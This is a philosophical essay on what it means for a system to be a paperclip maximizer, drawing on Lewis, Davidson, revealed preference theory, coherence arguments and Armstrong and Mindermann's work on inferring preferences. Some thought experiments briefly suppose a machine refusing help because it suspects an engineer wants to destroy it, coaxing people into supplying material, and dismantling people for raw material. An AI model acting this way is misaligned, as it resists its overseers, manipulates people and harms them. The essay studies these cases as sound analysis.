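A paperclip watcher is a hypothetical computer that predicts how many paperclips various possible futures will contain and ranks the futures by that number, but has no motors, screen or network connection. It isn't a paperclip maximizer, because it takes no actions. Its ranking alone doesn't show that it prefers futures with more paperclips, since a spreadsheet can sort futures the same way. An engineer could connect the list to motors so that the machine pursued the futures with the most paperclips, or so that it pursued those with the fewest and melted every paperclip it found. Until someone makes the connection, nothing seems to determine whether the list expresses a preference for more paperclips or fewer.

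The Weather Watchers don't have this problem if they would be pleased by rain and disappointed by drought. In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley reports Strawson's view that wanting is more closely tied to pleasant and unpleasant experience than to action. Roughley agrees that the Weather Watchers undermine the dispositional account of wanting but finds little argument for Strawson's alternative. Even if Strawson is right, it would not help a machine without feelings. Such a machine seems to need some tendency to act, if only under conditions that never arise, before its ranking can count as a preference for more paperclips.

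### Machines that are unusual for their kind

One could also look for the missing tendency in other machines of the same kind. In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain", Lewis imagined a madman whose pain makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, but who has no inclination to prevent it. He also imagined a Martian whose pain affects his behaviour much as ours does but consists of cavities inflating in his feet. Lewis wanted a theory on which both are in pain. On his theory, the Martian is in pain because the inflation plays the role of pain in Martians, and the madman is in pain because he is in the physical state that plays that role in most humans, though not in him.

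Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, extends this idea to beliefs and desires, and uses a pocket calculator to make it seem less strange. In one model of calculator, a certain hardware state amounts to having the number 6099241494 stored in register 17. One unit has a manufacturing defect that changes the state's effects. Someone who examined only that unit would have no reason to read the state as that number. Lewis says the unit still has the number in register 17, because that is what the state amounts to in calculators of this model.

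Suppose a factory builds 1,000 machines. In 997 of them, a certain memory state makes the machine choose whichever plan is expected to produce the most paperclips. In the other three, because of a wiring fault, the same state only makes the machine hum. On Lewis's view, these three machines could want paperclips, even though each, examined on its own, would just be a machine that hums.

Lewis admits that this is a drawback. A person's desires seem to be facts about that person, so it is odd for them to depend on what happens inside somebody else. He limits the oddity by insisting that exceptions cannot be too common, though he gives no exact threshold. If 997 machines hummed and three made paperclips, the state would not count as a desire for paperclips in the machines that hummed, and it might not count as one even in the other three.

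In most versions of the story, the paperclip maximizer is the only one of its kind, so there are no normal members of its kind to compare it with. But Lewis's method also considers the same individual at other times, and as it might have been in other circumstances. A unique machine could ignore its goal one day and still have it, if the same internal state usually leads it to make paperclips, or usually would have in other circumstances. It could not still have the goal if it ignored it on nearly every day and in nearly every circumstance.

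Sometimes the relevant kind is unclear. A machine might have the same hardware as a million office computers and the same program as ten paperclip makers. Lewis prefers populations in which the individual is typical, and natural kinds such as species, but he concedes that his criteria don't settle every hard case. If different choices of kind lead to different desires, the machine's desires are to that extent indeterminate. We could then credit it only with the desires that every eligible interpretation assigns or, more daringly, with every desire that at least one of them assigns.

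### Knowing which action is best and taking another

Now suppose the machine is neither jammed nor wired unusually. It compares taking some free wire with polishing its casing and works out that taking the wire would produce more paperclips. Nothing prevents it from taking the wire, but it polishes its casing anyway. Philosophers call the human equivalent weakness of will, or akrasia, which means freely and intentionally doing one thing while judging that another would be better.

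R. M. Hare denied that this can happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) summarizes his argument. He held that the function of a judgment like "I ought to do this" is to guide conduct, so anyone who accepts it must also accept the command "Let me do this". Anyone who sincerely accepts a command to themselves obeys it when the time comes, if they can. People who seem to be exceptions must therefore have been unable to help it, or have only been repeating what others think one ought to do. The entry offers a counterexample from J. L. Austin, in which a diner takes two portions of ice cream when there is only one for each person. He may be going against his principles, but he does it calmly and without losing control. If Hare's argument applied to the machine, the polishing would show that it couldn't take the wire or didn't really judge that to be the better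 action.

Donald Davidson's "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" tries to make room for such cases without cutting the link between judgment and action. He begins with three principles, each of which he finds hard to deny. Somewhat simplified, they are:

- **P1.** If someone wants to do *a* more than *b*, and believes that they are free to do either, then they will do *a* if they intentionally do one or the other.
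- **P2.** If someone judges that doing *a* would be better than doing *b*, then they want to do *a* more than *b*.
- **P3.** People sometimes intentionally do *b* even though they believe *a* is open to them and judge that, all things considered, *a* would be better.

P1 and P2 seem to rule out P3. Whoever judges *a* to be better wants it more, and whoever wants it more does it.

Davidson's solution depends on the words "all things considered", which appear in P3 but not in P2. The judgment in P3 is that a body of reasons, taken together, favours *a*. The judgment in P2 is unconditionally that *a* is better. The encyclopedia compares the judgment in P3 to Hercule Poirot's remarking that all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard, before he has concluded that Mustard did it. Similarly, a weak-willed person sees that their reasons taken together favour *a* but never concludes that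 *a* is better. They don't contradict themselves, but they are irrational, because they violate what Davidson calls the principle of continence, that we should do whatever our total available reasons support.

A machine could work like this if one part reported that all the available data favour taking the wire, but the part that commits the machine to a plan failed to act on the report. Yet Davidson's solution leaves less room for a weak-willed paperclip maximizer than it seems to, because P1 still holds. If the machine intentionally polishes its casing while believing that it is free to take the wire, P1 implies that it does not want to take the wire more. Davidson allows that an agent may not want what its reasons support, but not that it may intentionally do one thing while wanting more to do another that it believes it is free to do. So if a paperclip maximizer is something that wants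 paperclips above all, the machine is not one while it is polishing, although it may become one again later.

P2 is also a different kind of claim when we apply it to a paperclip maximizer. Most agents can judge that an action would produce more paperclips without wanting to do it at all. But a paperclip maximizer is an agent for which "this would produce more paperclips" has the role that "this would be better" has in P2. Rejecting P2 for the machine therefore comes close to denying that it has the goal of maximizing paperclips.

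Many philosophers think Davidson concedes too little in the human case. Michael Bratman describes Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine although he has to get up early. Sam admits that it would be best to abstain and that he is drinking anyway. He seems to have reached the unconditional judgment that abstaining is best, which Davidson's principles do not allow while he is still drinking. *Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* (1980) argues that Davidson merely rephrases the problem, and rejects P2 instead. Alfred Mele likewise argues that how strongly an agent wants something can differ from how highly the agent values it. For instance, a reward that seems close may influence the agent more than the agent thinks it should.

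On Mele's view, a machine could value paperclips above everything and still polish its casing, because the dull casing in front of it motivates it more strongly than the thought of distant wire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that such an agent may begin to look like the victim of an alien force rather than someone acting freely. If the machine always lapsed, its evaluation would never motivate it. The evaluation would then be much like the paperclip watcher's list, and we would again have to ask what made it an expression of the machine's own goal. Mele's view can accommodate many lapses, but probably not a machine that always lapses.

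Weakness of will can even produce more paperclips. Nomy Arpaly describes Emily, who believes she ought to finish a doctorate in chemistry, although her growing unhappiness is good evidence that she should leave. Arpaly thinks that if Emily quits on impulse, she acts rationally even though she acts against her best judgment. Similarly, a machine might badly underestimate the value of some wire, judge that it should leave the wire alone, and take it anyway. It would then have more paperclips than a machine that followed the same mistaken judgment. But it would not meet the definition of a paperclip maximizer, because it did not take the action it expected to produce the most paperclips.

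### Defective maximizers

Calling a machine faulty assumes a standard that it fails to meet. Ruth Millikan's theory of functions explains how a thing can belong to a kind and still fail to do what things of that kind are for. Hearts exist today partly because earlier hearts pumped blood and so helped their owners survive and reproduce. That history gives a heart the function of pumping, and a diseased heart still has that function even if it can't pump. Unlike Lewis, Millikan doesn't require things of a kind to usually succeed. The function of sperm is to fertilize an egg, for example, though very few do.

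A line of machines could therefore be for making paperclips even if every unit now in use was broken, provided that the design survived because earlier units worked. Of these views, this one allows for the most failure, but a thing can have a function without wanting anything, as a broken toaster does. Another drawback is that functions depend on history. Millikan accepts that an exact double of a person, formed by a chance collision of molecules, would have no beliefs or intentions. A machine that came together by accident and filled a warehouse with paperclips would presumably have no purpose either, so it could not be defective if it stopped.

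Christine Korsgaard applies the idea of a defective member of a kind to actions, which she compares to houses. A house is supposed to provide shelter, so one that lets in the rain is a bad house, but the person who built it was still building a house, only badly. Similarly, she thinks an action is supposed to make the agent the unified author of what it does. An action that leaves the agent at odds with itself is defective but still an action. She also argues that a principle can guide us only if we can violate it.

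This offers another way to read the wiki's claim that an agent takes the action that maximizes its preferences. Like "A house provides shelter", the claim could state a standard that some agents fail to meet. A paperclip maximizer that polished its casing instead of making paperclips would then be a bad paperclip maximizer, just as a house that leaks is a bad house. But a machine whose ranking of outcomes had no influence on its choices would not be a maximizer at all, just as a heap of bricks is not a house. There is no obvious place to draw the line between a bad maximizer and something that isn't one. Korsgaard argues that the standards of agency also include Kant's moral law, so she would probably count a machine that dismantled people for raw material as defective however many paperclips it made.

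Enoch's "Agency, Shmagency" asks why failing to meet such a standard should matter to anyone, since one could be content to be a shmagent instead of an agent. David Velleman and Luca Ferrero reply that a chess player can leave the game and ask whether it is worth playing, but we can't step outside agency to decide whether to take part in it. Anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already deliberating about reasons, which is what agents do. Enoch answers that being unable to stop doing something does not give us a reason to do it well. Someone who could not stop playing chess, for example, might still have no reason to care about checkmate.

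Even if the reply from inescapability shows that anyone who deliberates must be an agent, it doesn't show that an agent must be a paperclip maximizer. The machine that usually makes paperclips and sometimes polishes its casing may be a defective paperclip maximizer, or it may be a fully functional agent that usually wants paperclips and sometimes wants a shiny casing. We couldn't tell which from a record of its output. Its response to its own lapses would be more informative. If it later traces the polishing to a faulty circuit and replaces the circuit to prevent another lapse, it is treating the polishing as a mistake. If it understands the circuit and could easily replace it, but orders more polish instead, we have less reason to think that it wants paperclips above all.

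## If preferences are read off from behaviour, can any agent fail to maximize?

Some economists have held that an agent prefers whatever it chooses, and that its desires are nothing more than a pattern in what it does. On this view, a machine that usually makes paperclips but sometimes polishes its casing prefers polishing whenever it polishes, so it hasn't failed at anything. The polishing is puzzling only if the machine's desires are something more than this pattern.

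### Samuelson's proposal

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to rebuild the theory of consumer choice without mental states, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). An economist can't observe Mimi's preferences, but can observe that she bought x when she could have bought y. Under this approach, now called revealed preference theory, her purchase shows that she prefers x to y or is indifferent between them, and preferring consists only in making such choices.

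The proposal would be empty if it fitted every possible series of choices, so it needs a consistency condition. Let C(S) be the set of options that an agent picks when it chooses repeatedly from a menu S. The weak axiom of revealed preference, or WARP, is:

If x and y are both on the menus S and T, x is in C(S), and y is in C(T), then x is also in C(T).

Under the axiom, an agent that picks x when y is available never picks y without x from a menu that has both. Suppose a machine takes wire when it can have wire or polish. If it takes only the polish when it can have wire, polish or a magnet, it violates the axiom, and an observer can see the violation.

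Hausman's *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* sets out the theorem behind the proposal. Let xRy mean that the agent picks x from some menu that includes y. If the agent faces all the relevant menus and its choices satisfy WARP, then R is complete and transitive, and the agent always picks the options that R ranks highest. R is complete because the agent must pick something from a menu of just x and y. To see that R is transitive, suppose xRy and yRz, and offer the agent all three options. If it picks z, WARP implies that it also picks y. If it picks y, WARP implies that it also picks x. The agent therefore picks x in every case, so xRz.

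If an agent's preference ranking is only a record of its choices, the agent cannot fall short of that ranking. An agent that violates the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) has no such ranking to fall short of. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer wrote in 2008 that in the standard approach "the terms 'utility maximization' and 'choice' are synonymous". If so, weakness of will is impossible. A machine that chooses 100 times between taking free wire and polishing its casing, and takes the wire 99 times, counts as indifferent between the two. One could say instead that its tastes changed for a day, or that it violated WARP, but as Hausman notes, it is hard to see how one could decide between these descriptions from choices alone.

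### Menus and beliefs

The economist Amartya Sen objected that the same choice can express different preferences, depending on what other options are available. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of one of his examples, a dinner guest, Erna, can take the last apple in the fruit basket or take nothing. She would like the apple but takes nothing out of politeness. If there is also an orange in the basket, she takes the apple. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), although Erna isn't confused. Taking nothing when one apple is left expresses her preference for good manners, whereas taking nothing from a full basket would suggest that she didn't want fruit.

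A menu can also give the agent information. A visitor may prefer staying for tea to going home, but leave if the host also offers cocaine. A paperclip machine might likewise accept wire from an engineer who offers wire or nothing, but refuse it from one who also offers a hand grenade, because it suspects that the second engineer wants to destroy it. These choices violate WARP, but refusing may well be the best way to get more paperclips.

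A defender of revealed preference can reply that Erna never faced the same option twice, because taking the last apple is different from taking an apple and leaving an orange. Hausman shows that this kind of reply can excuse any inconsistency, so the axiom would rule nothing out. If Jack prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, we can remove the circle by treating "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" as different options. To prevent this, the philosopher John Broome suggests treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. That requires a view about what it is rational to care about, which a record of choices doesn't contain.

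Hausman's main objection is that choice depends on belief as well as preference. At the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, Romeo finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison. She is alive, so his options include eloping with her. If choice defines preference, Romeo prefers death to eloping with Juliet. The objection also applies to machines. Suppose a machine can open one of two crates and wrongly believes that the one with wire for 500 paperclips is empty. It opens the other and makes 100. By Samuelson's definition, it prefers 100 paperclips to 500 and so isn't a paperclip maximizer, even though it chose that crate only because of a false belief about the other one.

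Hausman considers several ways to save the definition. One is to define preference by what an agent would choose if it had the option. But hypothetical choices are no easier to observe than preferences, and they too depend on beliefs. If King Charles had a blue button that kept the United States in NATO and a red button that took it out, we couldn't predict which he would press without knowing what he thought the buttons did. Another is to say that economists use "preference" in a technical sense, in which Romeo really does prefer death. Hausman answers that economists don't use it consistently. When Donald Trump won the presidency, shares in private prisons rose, because Hillary Clinton had proposed closing them. Economists explain this by what investors believed and by their preference for higher returns, although investors can't simply choose a higher return. A paperclip maximizer likewise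 can't choose whether its engineers deliver wire tomorrow, but it would be strange to deny that it prefers that they do.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma proposes that an agent's beliefs determine its options. On this view, the machine chose between "a crate that I think is empty" and "a crate that I think has wire in it", and its choice was sensible. Hausman replies that an observer can no longer see what the machine chose without first finding out what it believes. This seems right, and it defeats Samuelson's aim. Choices are evidence about preferences once we know something about beliefs, but they can't replace preferences.

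### How everything comes out as a maximizer

WARP is testable because the same option can appear on more than one menu. If we describe every option as a complete history of the world, no option appears twice, so WARP can't be tested. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, imagines an agent that swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. It ends up with an apple again, three pence poorer. But it may have wanted a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3, in which case it got everything it wanted.

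We can apply the same method to a machine that does the opposite of what a paperclip maximizer should. Suppose the machine could spend the year in three ways, and it spends the year melting paperclips. We assign utility 1 to the exact history it produces and 0 to every other history.

| How the machine could spend the year | Change in the number of paperclips | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Bending wire into paperclips | +1,000 | 0 |
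| Standing idle | 0 | 0 |
| Melting every paperclip it finds | −500 | 1 |

The machine's actual history has a utility of 1 and no history has more, so the machine is a perfect maximizer. If it had stood idle instead, we would have put the 1 in the second row, and it would still have been a perfect maximizer.

This utility function depends on exactly how the year turns out, including matters of luck. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives a construction, which he says others had used before him, that works for any deterministic policy. Let π(h) be the action that the policy gives after the history h. For every history h and action a, define

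U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy for T steps gets one point at each step, for a total of T, and no agent can get more. It gets each point for taking the action that the policy gives, however the world responds, so its expected total is also T, whatever probabilities we assign to events. Any agent with some chance of departing from the policy has a lower expected total. So every deterministic policy maximizes expected utility for some utility function, whether it makes paperclips, melts them or ignores them.

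A machine that tosses a coin before every action doesn't have a deterministic policy, but it is even easier to describe as a maximizer. If we assign every history the same utility, all of the machine's options are equally good, so it maximizes utility however the coin lands.

This is consistent with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which is about how an agent ranks gambles. Shah points out that someone who watches a deterministic agent sees only which history it brings about, and can always rank that history above the others. The theorem is more useful to an agent that already has beliefs and preferences and wants to act on them consistently. It is also more informative if the outcomes are states of the world at one moment instead of whole histories, but Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system would care only about such states. For example, a paperclip maximizer that counts how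 many seconds each paperclip lasts cares about the whole history.

### Coherence arguments

The triviality of these utility functions matters to an argument about advanced AI. According to coherence arguments, an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will follow a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse by the agent's own preferences and sometimes does better. A very intelligent agent would notice this and correct it, so we should expect it to maximize expected utility. Many people who accept this also expect such an agent to pursue some goal in a way that endangers everyone else.

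Shah objects to the last step. He imagines a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter "A", and an agent that looks up its actions in a randomly filled table. All three maximize expected utility for some utility function, and there is no particular way to exploit them, but none of them seems to be pursuing a goal. Shah argues that adding intelligence need not change this, because the twitching robot could contain a part that predicts the future very accurately but has no effect on how it twitches. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but he is disputing the claim that intelligence alone implies having goals. He does expect an agent that explicitly represents and maximizes a utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because people can only write down fairly simple functions.

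Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but denies that this makes coherence irrelevant, because a consideration can make some behaviour less likely without making it impossible. More importantly, she argues, coherence constrains an agent's behaviour together with its internal states. Suppose the twitching creature, whom she calls Alex, has beliefs and preferences and doesn't want to twitch. An observer can invent a utility function that the twitching maximizes, but Alex still has a reason to stop.

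Grace's Assistant-Bot is more realistic. It buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and then accepts a discount of $1 a week for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership without morning classes. The bot might have wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it wants the user to have a good membership and to save money, and weighs these goals inconsistently from one decision to the next, it is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards. It then has a reason to change, if it can notice and fix the problem.

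She also compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars behave the same way now, but we should expect the second to drive away eventually. Two machines that melt paperclips could differ in the same way. Suppose one ranks fewer paperclips above more, while the other ranks more above fewer but has a fault that sends every paperclip to the furnace. Only the second has a reason to look for a fault. Their behaviour so far may not distinguish them, but their internal states lead to different predictions.

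Grace guesses that becoming more coherent will usually make an agent more goal-directed. A creature that treats a red ball as worth anything between ten and fifteen blue balls will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to develop a desire for one elaborate sequence of trades, or for riding a dolphin. She doesn't know how strong the pressure towards coherence is, since humans have remained incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years, and she allows that coherence arguments may not apply to something that only tends to behave in certain ways. Her position is compatible with Shah's claim about what intelligence logically implies, but it doesn't help a behaviourist, because it depends on Alex having preferences that its twitching doesn't reveal.

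The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to an earlier step, arguing that none of the theorems people cite shows that an agent must maximize expected utility or else be liable to follow dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which show that someone with inconsistent degrees of belief will accept bets that guarantee a loss, constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

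Thornley's main doubt is about completeness. Imagine a machine that wants both paperclips and staples but has no exchange rate between them. It prefers 100 paperclips to 99, but it neither has a preference nor is indifferent between 80 staples and either number of paperclips. It might swap 100 paperclips for the staples and then swap the staples for 99 paperclips, which leaves it with one fewer paperclip and no gain. But its preferences don't force it to make both swaps. Thornley suggests that it never choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, it would refuse to swap the staples for 99 paperclips because it had already given up 100.

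Shah replies that the mistake is harmless, because plain-English summaries of theorems often omit assumptions and the complete class theorem still supports the conclusion for agents with complete and transitive preferences. Thornley answers that coherence arguments were supposed to show that advanced agents will have such preferences, so that can't be one of their premises.

In the main reply to his positive proposal, *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete those preferences. They treat such an agent as a group of subagents with different goals. Suppose one part of the machine counts paperclips, another counts staples, and each can veto a trade. A coin toss will decide whether somebody offers the machine three staples for a paperclip or three paperclips for a staple. The part that would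 lose by the offer will veto it. If both parts agree beforehand to accept either offer, the machine gains on average ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 paperclip and, by the same calculation, one staple, so both have a reason to agree.

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley blames the veto rule, which he calls "myopic" because it compares each offer only with what the agent has now. He says agents with incomplete preferences can follow other rules. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supports him with formal results meant to show that such agents need not play dominated strategies. In the coin-toss example, the machine could accept both trades without having a settled exchange rate, since many different rates are compatible with both. Bales nevertheless suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how an AI system behaves. He finds a different gap in the case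 for expected utility, because nobody has shown that violating continuity guarantees a loss. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid even the smallest risk of some terrible outcome, but it might avoid that risk in return.

For the paperclip maximizer, whose preferences are complete anyway, what matters is that a strategy is dominated only if it is worse in some respect the agent cares about. Grace imagines an airline boasting that it has exploited a passenger who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home. The passenger is back where he started with less money, but he wanted to spend some time in Paris. An observer therefore can't tell from behaviour alone that an agent has failed by choosing a dominated strategy, because the observer first needs to know what the agent wants.

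### Counting only paperclips

Bales concludes that we learn nothing about an agent's behaviour from the fact that it maximizes expected utility unless we limit which utility functions it could have. The name "paperclip maximizer" limits them very strictly, since only the number of paperclips in a history matters. By this measure, melting is the worst of the three ways to spend the year, with 1,500 fewer paperclips than the best. The twitching robot also fails if it could have made paperclips instead.

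Limiting preferences to the number of paperclips also makes consistency testable again. Two histories with the same number of paperclips count as equally good, however much they differ in other ways, so nobody can excuse an inconsistent choice by describing the outcomes in more detail. If a machine knowingly takes 400 paperclips over 300 on Monday and 300 over 400 on Tuesday, with no effect on later production, it can't be maximizing paperclips on both days. Broome wanted a theory of rationality to rule out such excuses. The limit does this, but only for agents that care about nothing except paperclips.

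We have to limit which utility functions we can attribute to the machine before we look at its behaviour. An observer who first watches the machine melt paperclips and then chooses a utility function can always find one that it maximizes. But if the engineers announce in January that they will judge the machine by its paperclips in December, the machine can do badly.

Even if we limit the utility function, we can still explain away bad results by attributing strange beliefs to the machine. Suppose it thinks that melting 500 paperclips has a probability p of prompting a factory to send 15,000 new ones. It then expects melting to add 15,000p − 500 paperclips. If p is greater than 0.1, this is more than the 1,000 it would get from bending wire. So if we are free to attribute such a belief to the machine, we can describe it as a paperclip maximizer that is badly wrong about factories. Bales notes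 that we need to constrain beliefs as well as utilities, for instance by assuming that the agent's probabilities roughly follow its evidence.

He considers this need for prior knowledge a serious drawback, because the coherence argument seemed to allow predictions about advanced AI from very few assumptions. Expected utility theory doesn't supply the limits. One could try to find them by studying how developers train current systems, or by arguing that capable agents tend to have simple utility functions, but either way the prediction depends on what the agent is likely to want.

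Under pure behaviourism, the melting machine, the twitching robot and anything else that behaves at all are maximizers. "Paperclip maximizer" can be false of something only because it specifies what to count. A behaviourist can therefore say that the melting machine isn't a paperclip maximizer, but not that it is a failed one. The machine also does badly if we count staples, yet nobody would call it a failed staple maximizer. To say that it has failed at making paperclips, we need a reason other than its behaviour to think that paperclips are the right thing to count.

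## What could make paperclips, rather than something else, a system's goal?

An observer couldn't work out what a machine wants just from knowing exactly what it would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can describe any machine as a successful maximizer of some trivial utility function, or as a failed maximizer of anything, including paperclips.

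### One policy, three descriptions

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into two parts. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all the agent's intelligence, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function fit a policy π if p(R) = π.

The machine melts 500 paperclips when it could bend wire into 1,000 new ones or stand idle. If we measure reward in thousands of paperclips, at least three descriptions fit the machine.

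| Description | How the planner chooses | Reward for bending, idling and melting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational paperclip-hater | Highest reward | −1, 0, 0.5 | Melts |
| Paperclip-lover that always chooses worst | Lowest reward | 1, 0, −0.5 | Melts |
| Fixed rule | Melts whatever the rewards are | 0, 0, 0 | Melts |

The first two rows differ by two minus signs, which cancel. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function R as p would treat −R, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged. A machine that fills a warehouse with paperclips could therefore be one that hates paperclips and always chooses the option it likes least.

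The fixed rule is compatible with any reward function. Its planner ignores the reward function, so the machine would still melt paperclips if we replaced the zeros with a reward for staples or for music. Therefore, for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. Watching the machine for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy.

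The choice of description matters to anyone who wants to help the machine. If it hates paperclips, a helper should buy it a bigger furnace, but if it loves them, the helper should take the furnace away and make paperclips for it. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues to show what happens if the helper can't rule out any reward function. Whatever the helper does, there is some reward function under which its shortfall from the best result is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

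### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists usually prefer simple explanations, but that preference doesn't rule out the paperclip-lover that always chooses the worst plan. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. A programmer could write the melting machine's rule as "maximize minus the number of paperclips" or as "minimize the number of paperclips". The second version, which treats paperclips as the reward and picks the worst plan, is if anything slightly shorter. More generally, reversing a planner and a reward function takes only a few extra instructions, so a description and its reverse always have similar complexity.

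The fixed rule also does well on simplicity. If a planner and reward function fit a policy, running the planner on the reward function generates that policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy itself. The fixed rule consists of the policy and a few extra instructions, so it is close to this minimum. A rational planner with a reward for doing exactly what the policy does is also close to it.

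Both arguments assume a reasonable programming language. Somebody could make their favorite description the simplest by inventing a language in which a single symbol stands for it, but this only builds their preferred answer into the language.

For humans, Armstrong and Mindermann think the true description is probably more complex than these degenerate ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct account of what those people wanted would have to include how much of each price was due to the irrelevant number. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this step as a conjecture, supported by evidence that people disagree about what is rational.

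The step is less persuasive for a paperclip maximizer, whose goal and method are both short to write down. The shortest program for its policy might well be "predict the paperclips from each plan and take the plan with the most". Calling that a fixed rule would be a little misleading, since it contains the goal. So if we look at how the shortest program works, and not only at its length, we may find that it counts paperclips. We still wouldn't know whether to describe the melting machine as hating paperclips or as loving them and choosing badly.

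Other measures of complexity have similar problems. Penalizing long running times doesn't exclude the fixed rule, which takes no longer to run than the policy. If only the reward function has to be simple, a reward of zero for everything is the simplest choice. If only the planner has to be simple, we can use a trivial planner and put all the complexity into the reward. We could require the two to be about equally complex, but that would still allow a fixed rule for some situations and a tailor-made reward for the rest.

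Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what agents are likely to want or how they are likely to reason. Observation can't supply these. People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they presumably share some assumptions of this kind.

### Assuming that the machine is rational

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed an assumption that would exclude the perverse paperclip-lover. In what he calls the intentional stance, we treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. The most relevant alternative here is the physical stance, in which we predict behaviour from the laws of physics and the system's construction. Dennett holds that we are justified in attributing goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict it.

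*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) goes through some of the standard examples. Newton's laws directly explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, the mechanical description is an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and useful.

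The philosopher Steve Petersen points out in *Machines learning values* (2020) that we could say an ordinary paperclip-making machine wants to bend wire whenever it believes it is receiving some, but nobody is tempted to, because the machine fails as soon as the wire arrives at the wrong angle. Now suppose the machine could look for wire, protect its power supply, try new designs and check whether they worked. Petersen thinks that at some point we should say it literally wants to make paperclips, at the latest when it can coax people into bringing it more material.

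By this standard, the machine can have the goal of making paperclips without succeeding. Suppose it tried every door in an empty warehouse and then telephoned a steel supplier, but no wire ever arrived. "It wants to make paperclips" would still predict its behaviour better than anything we could easily say about its circuits. The melting machine would want fewer paperclips if it were equally resourceful about finding them and keeping its furnace hot. A machine that acts at random has no goal on this view, because no goal helps to predict its behaviour.

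A machine that melts paperclips could be described as hating paperclips and acting rationally, or as loving them and perversely acting against that preference. Both descriptions fit the same policy, so they predict the melting equally well. The intentional stance excludes the second by assuming from the start that the machine is rational. That assumption may be sensible, but the machine's behaviour doesn't prove it.

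Resourcefulness also helps determine what the goal is. Philosophers have long discussed whether a frog that snaps at any small dark spot crossing its field of vision is after flies, food, or small dark spots. Petersen follows Dennett in doubting that there is always a definite answer, but he thinks there are fewer plausible answers for a more sophisticated creature. A frog that also used smell and hearing, learned from experience, and moved to another pond when people threw metal balls at it would more plausibly be after flies. Similarly, a machine that reacts only to the glint of bent wire could be pursuing paperclips, hairpins, or glints. If it rejects hairpins, accepts plastic paperclips, and tests whether its products hold paper together, it is much more plausibly pursuing paperclips.

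Lewis set out a related method in "Radical Interpretation" (1974). He imagined an interpreter who knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. One of his principles is that Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of what Karl does. Another, the principle of charity, is that they should be reasonable for someone with Karl's life history to have.

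Charity about desires is hard to apply to a paperclip maximizer, because it is hard to imagine a life history that makes it reasonable to want nothing but paperclips. An interpreter who applied the principle strictly might decide that the machine wanted to please its owners. But charity about beliefs helps with the melting machine. Suppose it has records of a factory sending 15,000 new paperclips each of the last 50 times somebody melted 500, and it doesn't know that the factory has just closed. Melting is then a reasonable way to try to get more paperclips. If the machine also stops melting them when it learns of the closure, the best interpretation is that it wanted paperclips all along, although it has only ever destroyed them. Without such records, the interpreter could reach the same conclusion only by giving the machine an unreasonable belief, and should prefer to say that it wants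 fewer paperclips. The random machine's choices make little sense unless it is indifferent to the results.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison between stances into a calculation. They compare two hypotheses about a system. If it is a device, it reacts to its inputs according to some rule. If it is an agent, it pursues some goal. Let M_d be the average probability that the devices under consideration would have acted as the system did, and M_g the same for the agents. If both hypotheses are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

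P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Each agent takes a best action for its goal with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks at random among the remaining actions. The calculation averages over goals and over every value of ε from 0 to 1.

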